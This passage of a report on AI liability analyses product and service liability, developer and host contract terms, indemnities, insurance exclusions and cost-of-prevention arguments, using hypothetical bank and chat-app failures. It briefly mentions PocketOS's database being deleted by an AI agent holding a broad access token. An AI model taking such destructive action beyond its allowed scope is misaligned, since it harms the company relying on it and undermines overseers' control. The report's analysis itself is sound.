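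Suppose the user who went to hospital after the chat app's wrong answer about two medicines lives in California. If the app is a product, the user has unusually good evidence for the risk-utility test, because the developer had already built a safer design: the version before the update, which warned about the combination more often. The companies would have to show that the update's benefits outweighed the extra danger. They would also argue again that the answer was only information. The app maker and the developer could both be liable, even if the app maker never heard about the update.

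If the app is a service, the user must find out who was careless. The developer may have released the update without testing it on drug interactions, or the app maker may have advertised medical answers without checking them. If the app maker had no notice of the problem and ran sensible tests, it may owe nothing. The user would then have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to the customers of somebody else's app and failed to take reasonable care.

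The bank faces a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a buyer normally can't use product liability to recover money it lost only because a product worked badly. If the bank's loan assistant wrongly rejects 600 good borrowers who would each have brought in $1,500 of profit, the bank loses $900,000, but the rule would normally bar its claim because nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, that a commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance, so contract law should decide who bears the loss. PocketOS would face the same rule over its deleted database, unless a court treated the data as property separate from the software that deleted it.

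Calling the assistant a product therefore doesn't help the bank, and in Florida it could hurt the bank's case. The state's supreme court limited the economic loss rule to product cases in 2013, so a bank there might prefer to argue that the integrator performed a service carelessly. The bank would still have to show that the integrator owed it a duty beyond the contract, and the contract may cap what the bank can recover.

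## How contracts, terms of use and insurance move responsibility

A supervisor may hold a bank responsible for a bad loan decision, and a court may make a developer pay an injured user. Either company can pass on some of the cost if its contracts allow it. The bank can claim against the integrator, and the integrator against the developer. How much they recover depends largely on standard terms that the developer and the host wrote, which smaller customers usually accept without negotiating.

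### What developers and hosts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give business customers the models and their outputs "as is", with no warranty that an answer is accurate or that the service will keep running. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement promises slightly more, warranting that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That warranty helps a customer only if the documentation covers the point in dispute, and a developer is unlikely to have documented how many sound loans its model should approve. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The machine-written summary on its *OpenAI Business Terms* page indicates that the limit on OpenAI's liability has stayed the same.

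The table compares these terms with the June 2026 customer agreement of AWS, a host. AWS also has terms for particular services, which override the general agreement where they conflict.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None | Services materially match their documentation | None |
| Liability cap | Customer's fees for the previous 12 months | Customer's payments in the previous 12 months | Customer's payments in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
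| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities, and liability that the law doesn't let it limit |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those about its inputs or forbidden uses | Those about its application, its content or forbidden uses | Any about its use of the services |
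| Notice | 30 days before Anthropic ends the contract for convenience | Notice of an update that materially reduces functionality | 12 months before AWS drops a material function |

All three also exclude lost profits in an ordinary case. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* reports this type of clause at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim against someone else. The suppliers' indemnities cover copyright and some other intellectual property claims, but not claims for injury, discrimination or a customer's financial loss. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its outputs with another company's technology, which is how most integrators make their products. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, a customer loses the indemnity for outputs if it disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety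 features. Google Cloud lists only Google's own foundation models as covered on its Vertex AI platform, so a bank that rents another developer's model there would have to seek an indemnity from that developer.

The indemnities that customers give can matter more. Suppose the app maker in the consumer variant rents its model from OpenAI, and the injured user collects €400,000 from OpenAI under the EU's product liability rules. No contract can reduce what OpenAI owes the user. But because the claim concerns the customer's application, OpenAI could demand the money back from the app maker under the May 2025 terms, with no cap, even if a model update caused the fault. A court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the clause to a fault that was entirely OpenAI's. If the app maker has only €50,000, OpenAI still bears the other €350,000.

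Anthropic's version is narrower and would shift this cost only if the claim concerned the app maker's inputs or a forbidden use. AWS's is the broadest of the three, because almost any claim against a host over an AI application concerns a customer's use of the service.

The notice clauses offer little protection against a silent change. After OpenAI announces an update that materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. A bank could hardly rerun its test file and choose a replacement in that time. If the new version writes better code but rejects more creditworthy borrowers, OpenAI could also argue that functionality has improved. Anthropic's main terms set no notice period for changing a model.

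AWS's twelve months' notice may not cover the retirement of a single model, because it is unclear whether one model among many on a platform counts as a "material functionality". AWS can also end the agreement immediately if it loses its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses. A bank that needs a fixed retirement date for a model therefore needs it in its own contract. An EU bank needs a negotiated contract or an addendum for a critical function anyway, because these terms lack the audit rights and performance targets that DORA requires.

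### Terms that try to choose the category

A supplier can word its terms so that what it sells seems to belong in a legal category that carries less liability. OpenAI's agreement calls what it sells "Services", which fits the company's argument in American courts that ChatGPT is not a product. For US federal agencies, the same agreement defines the services as "commercial computer software". That procurement label determines what rights the government gets, so it wouldn't prove much in an injury case, but it does show that a company can use two labels for the same thing when each is useful.

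Courts and supervisors don't have to accept either label. As in *Garcia*, and under the EU directive and DORA, the category depends on what the supplier provides, whatever the contract calls it. The label matters most between the two companies that signed the contract, for example in a dispute over which implied warranties the supplier disclaimed.

A clause that identifies the seller can have more effect than one that names a service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Anthropic itself sells the Claude models on that platform, although AWS runs them. A European bank that buys Claude there accepts a services contract with Anthropic's Irish company. That contract makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it provides the bank with no ICT service. A developer that only licensed its weights to a host might make that argument, and Alibaba could make it more easily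 than Anthropic because AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the platform. A supervisor could still set aside both contracts and consider who performs the work.

Suppliers also restrict how customers use their services. Google Cloud bars customers from using its services for what it calls high-risk activities, and extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's category need not match the AI Act's list of high-risk purposes, and an authority applying the Act would look at what the customer does with the system. If a bank scores borrowers with a model whose terms forbid that use, it still has a high-risk system and has also broken its contract. The ban mainly protects the developer, which may escape the duty to cooperate under Article 25.

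OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the case of the user who took two medicines together, a court would probably give this clause limited weight, because it is foreseeable that people will ask chatbots about medicines. The clause would help OpenAI more if the app refused such questions or sent users to a pharmacist, because OpenAI's conduct would then match its terms.

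Providers most often shift responsibility by making customers responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic requires customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and where a person should review it, and to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's service terms make users of its agents responsible for the agents' actions, and for setting limits on the agents and overseeing them. AWS's responsible AI policy lets customers use its AI for lending decisions but requires them to assess the risks, test the system and arrange suitable human oversight. It also makes customers responsible for their own compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act.

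A bank supervisor has no reason to object to these clauses, because it already holds the bank responsible. But a clause can't remove a duty the law places on the developer, such as testing for systemic risk. It also doesn't bind a rejected applicant, who never agreed to it. In a negligence case between companies, the clause could be persuasive evidence that the customer should have checked. It would be less persuasive if the developer had withheld information the customer needed to check properly.

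Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with limits. Both developers choose Californian law for customers outside Europe, and the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That rule doesn't cover an ordinary bad update, which isn't wilful. Both developers also send most disputes to private arbitration, so courts may seldom rule on whether these caps hold.

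### Dividing a loss of €10 million

Suppose the update in the bank case costs the bank €10 million. The integrator built the assistant for this bank alone. The bank pays the integrator €1.2 million a year, and the integrator pays the developer €300,000 a year for the model. Each contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees. The host kept the service running and owes nothing.

If the integrator has broken its contract, for example by missing a minimum score on the bank's test file, it owes the bank €1.2 million. It can recover at most €300,000 of that from the developer. The table shows this result and three variations, in millions of euros.

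| Assumption | Bank bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers pay up to their caps | 8.8 (88%) | 0.9 (9%) | 0.3 (3%) |
| Developer owes nothing because it sold the model "as is" | 8.8 (88%) | 1.2 (12%) | 0 |
| Contracts exclude lost profit, which makes up €9.5 million of the loss | 9.5 (95%) | 0.2 (2%) | 0.3 (3%) |
| Bank has negotiated a €5 million cap with the integrator | 5.0 (50%) | 4.7 (47%) | 0.3 (3%) |

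The bank's real position is probably close to the third row or worse, because most of its loss from rejecting sound borrowers is lost profit on their loans. Under Anthropic's terms, the integrator would also struggle to show that the developer broke a promise. In the last row, the bank's better contract moves the cost to the integrator, while the developer, which made the change, pays no more than before.

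When the same fault affects many customers, the caps can leave the integrator with losses it cannot pass on. Suppose it sells the assistant to 20 banks on these terms, earning €24 million a year and paying the developer €6 million. If only one bank had a claim, the integrator might pass on the whole €1.2 million, because the developer's cap is now €6 million. But a fault in a model update is likely to affect all 20 banks. Together they could claim €24 million, while the developer's cap would stay at €6 million in total. The integrator would have to find the other €18 million and might go bankrupt, in which case the banks would not receive even the capped amounts.

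### What insurers exclude and what they sell

An integrator facing such a loss would normally turn to its insurer. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under whatever ordinary cover applied. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover with how insurers first handled hacking. They paid for hacking losses they had never priced, then wrote exclusions and began selling cyber policies.

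The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date. The broadest exclusion applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project.

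By 31 July 2026, Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. These records show that insurers may use the exclusions, but not how many customers' policies contain them. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

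The definition is also broad. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A bank's conventional credit scorecard is trained on data and returns a score. An insurer might call that score a response and treat the scorecard as generative AI, even though the bank's supervisor would not. The bank would answer that nobody calls a scorecard generative AI, and American courts usually interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it.

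General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so these exclusions matter more to the maker of the consumer chat app than to the bank. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty professional work, would usually cover an integrator's liability for a bank's financial loss. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions insurance and for directors' liability insurance. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify AI content from a third party. An integrator with this exclusion could have to pay its €0.9 million, or its €18 million, itself.

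Some insurers are selling the missing cover. In September, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms' liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that certain British insurers are writing AI into their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. A firm may still need several policies, because much of the exposure spans cyber, professional, directors' and general liability cover (Snape, 2026, *Does AI need its own insurance market?*).

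To price this cover, an underwriter needs evidence of how often a system fails, and insurers don't appear to have agreed on what evidence to use. One approach is to test the model before insuring it. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Armilla, a start-up, was offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London that could pay when a model performed worse than it had at first, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The bank's file of past borrowers would suit such a policy because it can be used to measure the same kind of decline.

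Another approach, planned by the San Francisco start-up Harbor, is to monitor a company's AI agents while they run, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that could see an agent's permissions might have charged a company like PocketOS more, or refused to cover it until the company limited what the access token could do.

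Ordinary security questionnaires are a poor way for insurers to assess AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites a finding that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The article is an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters better evidence, so the figure supports Kenneally's business. It is still plausible, since a password policy can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer.

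Simultaneous claims would remain a problem even with better evidence. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI camera passes a whole production run of defective goods, so one error leads to thousands of claims. If 80 banks shared one model and each lost €10 million after an update, the losses would total €800 million. An insurer can cover many houses because they rarely all burn down on the same day. With a shared model, the insurer would have to limit how many of one developer's customers it covers, or charge enough to survive a failure that affects them all.

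### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. A company that has to pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm. If the law makes someone pay who would have to spend more to prevent the same harm, society wastes money on prevention or suffers avoidable accidents.

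The argument is easy to apply to a kettle with bad wiring, because only the manufacturer can fix it at a reasonable price. It is harder to apply to a loan assistant, because the developer can repair the model but only the integrator and the bank know what they use it for. Suppose four integrators sell 80 banks assistants built on one developer's model, and the work costs the following amounts in a year.

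| Task | If the developer does it | If the four integrators do it | If the 80 banks do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each new version on loan files | €500,000 | €240,000 | €1.6 million |
| Repair a fault or work around it | €200,000 | €1.2 million | €8 million |

In this example, the integrators can test the model most cheaply, because they already understand lending and each test serves 20 banks. The developer would have to obtain loan files and learn what a good result looks like, then do the same for every other use of its model. But the developer can repair the model by far the most cheaply, since each bank would otherwise have to pay loan officers to review the rejections. It can also give notice of changes most cheaply, because one message spares four integrators from testing every day in case something has changed.

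No single company can prevent every kind of failure at the lowest cost, and making one company pay for everything would weaken the others' reasons to take care. A better rule would divide liability by task. The developer would pay for harm from changes it didn't announce or faults it knew about and didn't fix. The integrator would pay if it skipped the tests, and the bank would pay if it used the assistant for something the integrator hadn't tested.

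Standard terms divide liability differently. When both caps apply in the bank case, the developer bears at most 3% of the loss, whether or not it gave notice. The developer has another reason to be careful, since it could lose customers, but only if they can trace the fault to the update.

The caps have an economic justification. A developer charges the same price for a page of text whether it is a newsletter or a loan decision, and often can't tell which it is. If the developer had to cover every customer's losses in full, it would raise the price for everyone, and newsletter writers would pay for insurance that mostly benefits banks. A bank knows how much it stands to lose, so it can limit its reliance on the model or buy its own insurance. This is a good argument for capping liability for losses the developer couldn't foresee, but a weak one for applying the same cap when the developer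 changed the model without telling anyone, because notifying any customer costs the same few cents.

### Whether bargaining power sets the terms instead

If companies could bargain freely and at little cost, they would probably give each task to whoever could do it at the lowest cost. A critic would reply that the stronger side simply writes the terms. In March 2025 figures from TermScout, a contract-rating company, and Stanford's CodeX centre, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. AI vendors' products and customers differ widely, so terms based on the cost of prevention would probably vary more than this.

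Uniform terms don't prove that market power produced them. In *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler compared 647 software licences and found that companies offered much the same terms whether their market share was large or small. Small sellers may impose one-sided terms too, because few buyers compare liability clauses before they choose software. If so, more competition among developers would lower prices without necessarily improving liability caps.

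Buyers large enough to negotiate can get better terms. Hon, Millard and Walden interviewed cloud suppliers and customers for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) and found that the most negotiated terms included the supplier's liability and its right to change features without the customer's agreement. They expected improvements won in large deals to spread gradually to other customers. A big bank can probably get notice of updates and a higher liability cap from an integrator that needs its business. The integrator may have much less influence over the developer, so it can end up promising the bank things that the developer hasn't promised the integrator.

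The rejected applicants take no part in these negotiations. If a bank doesn't compensate them for their losses, it has no such cost to pass on, so even a perfectly balanced contract between the companies would leave those losses out of the price.
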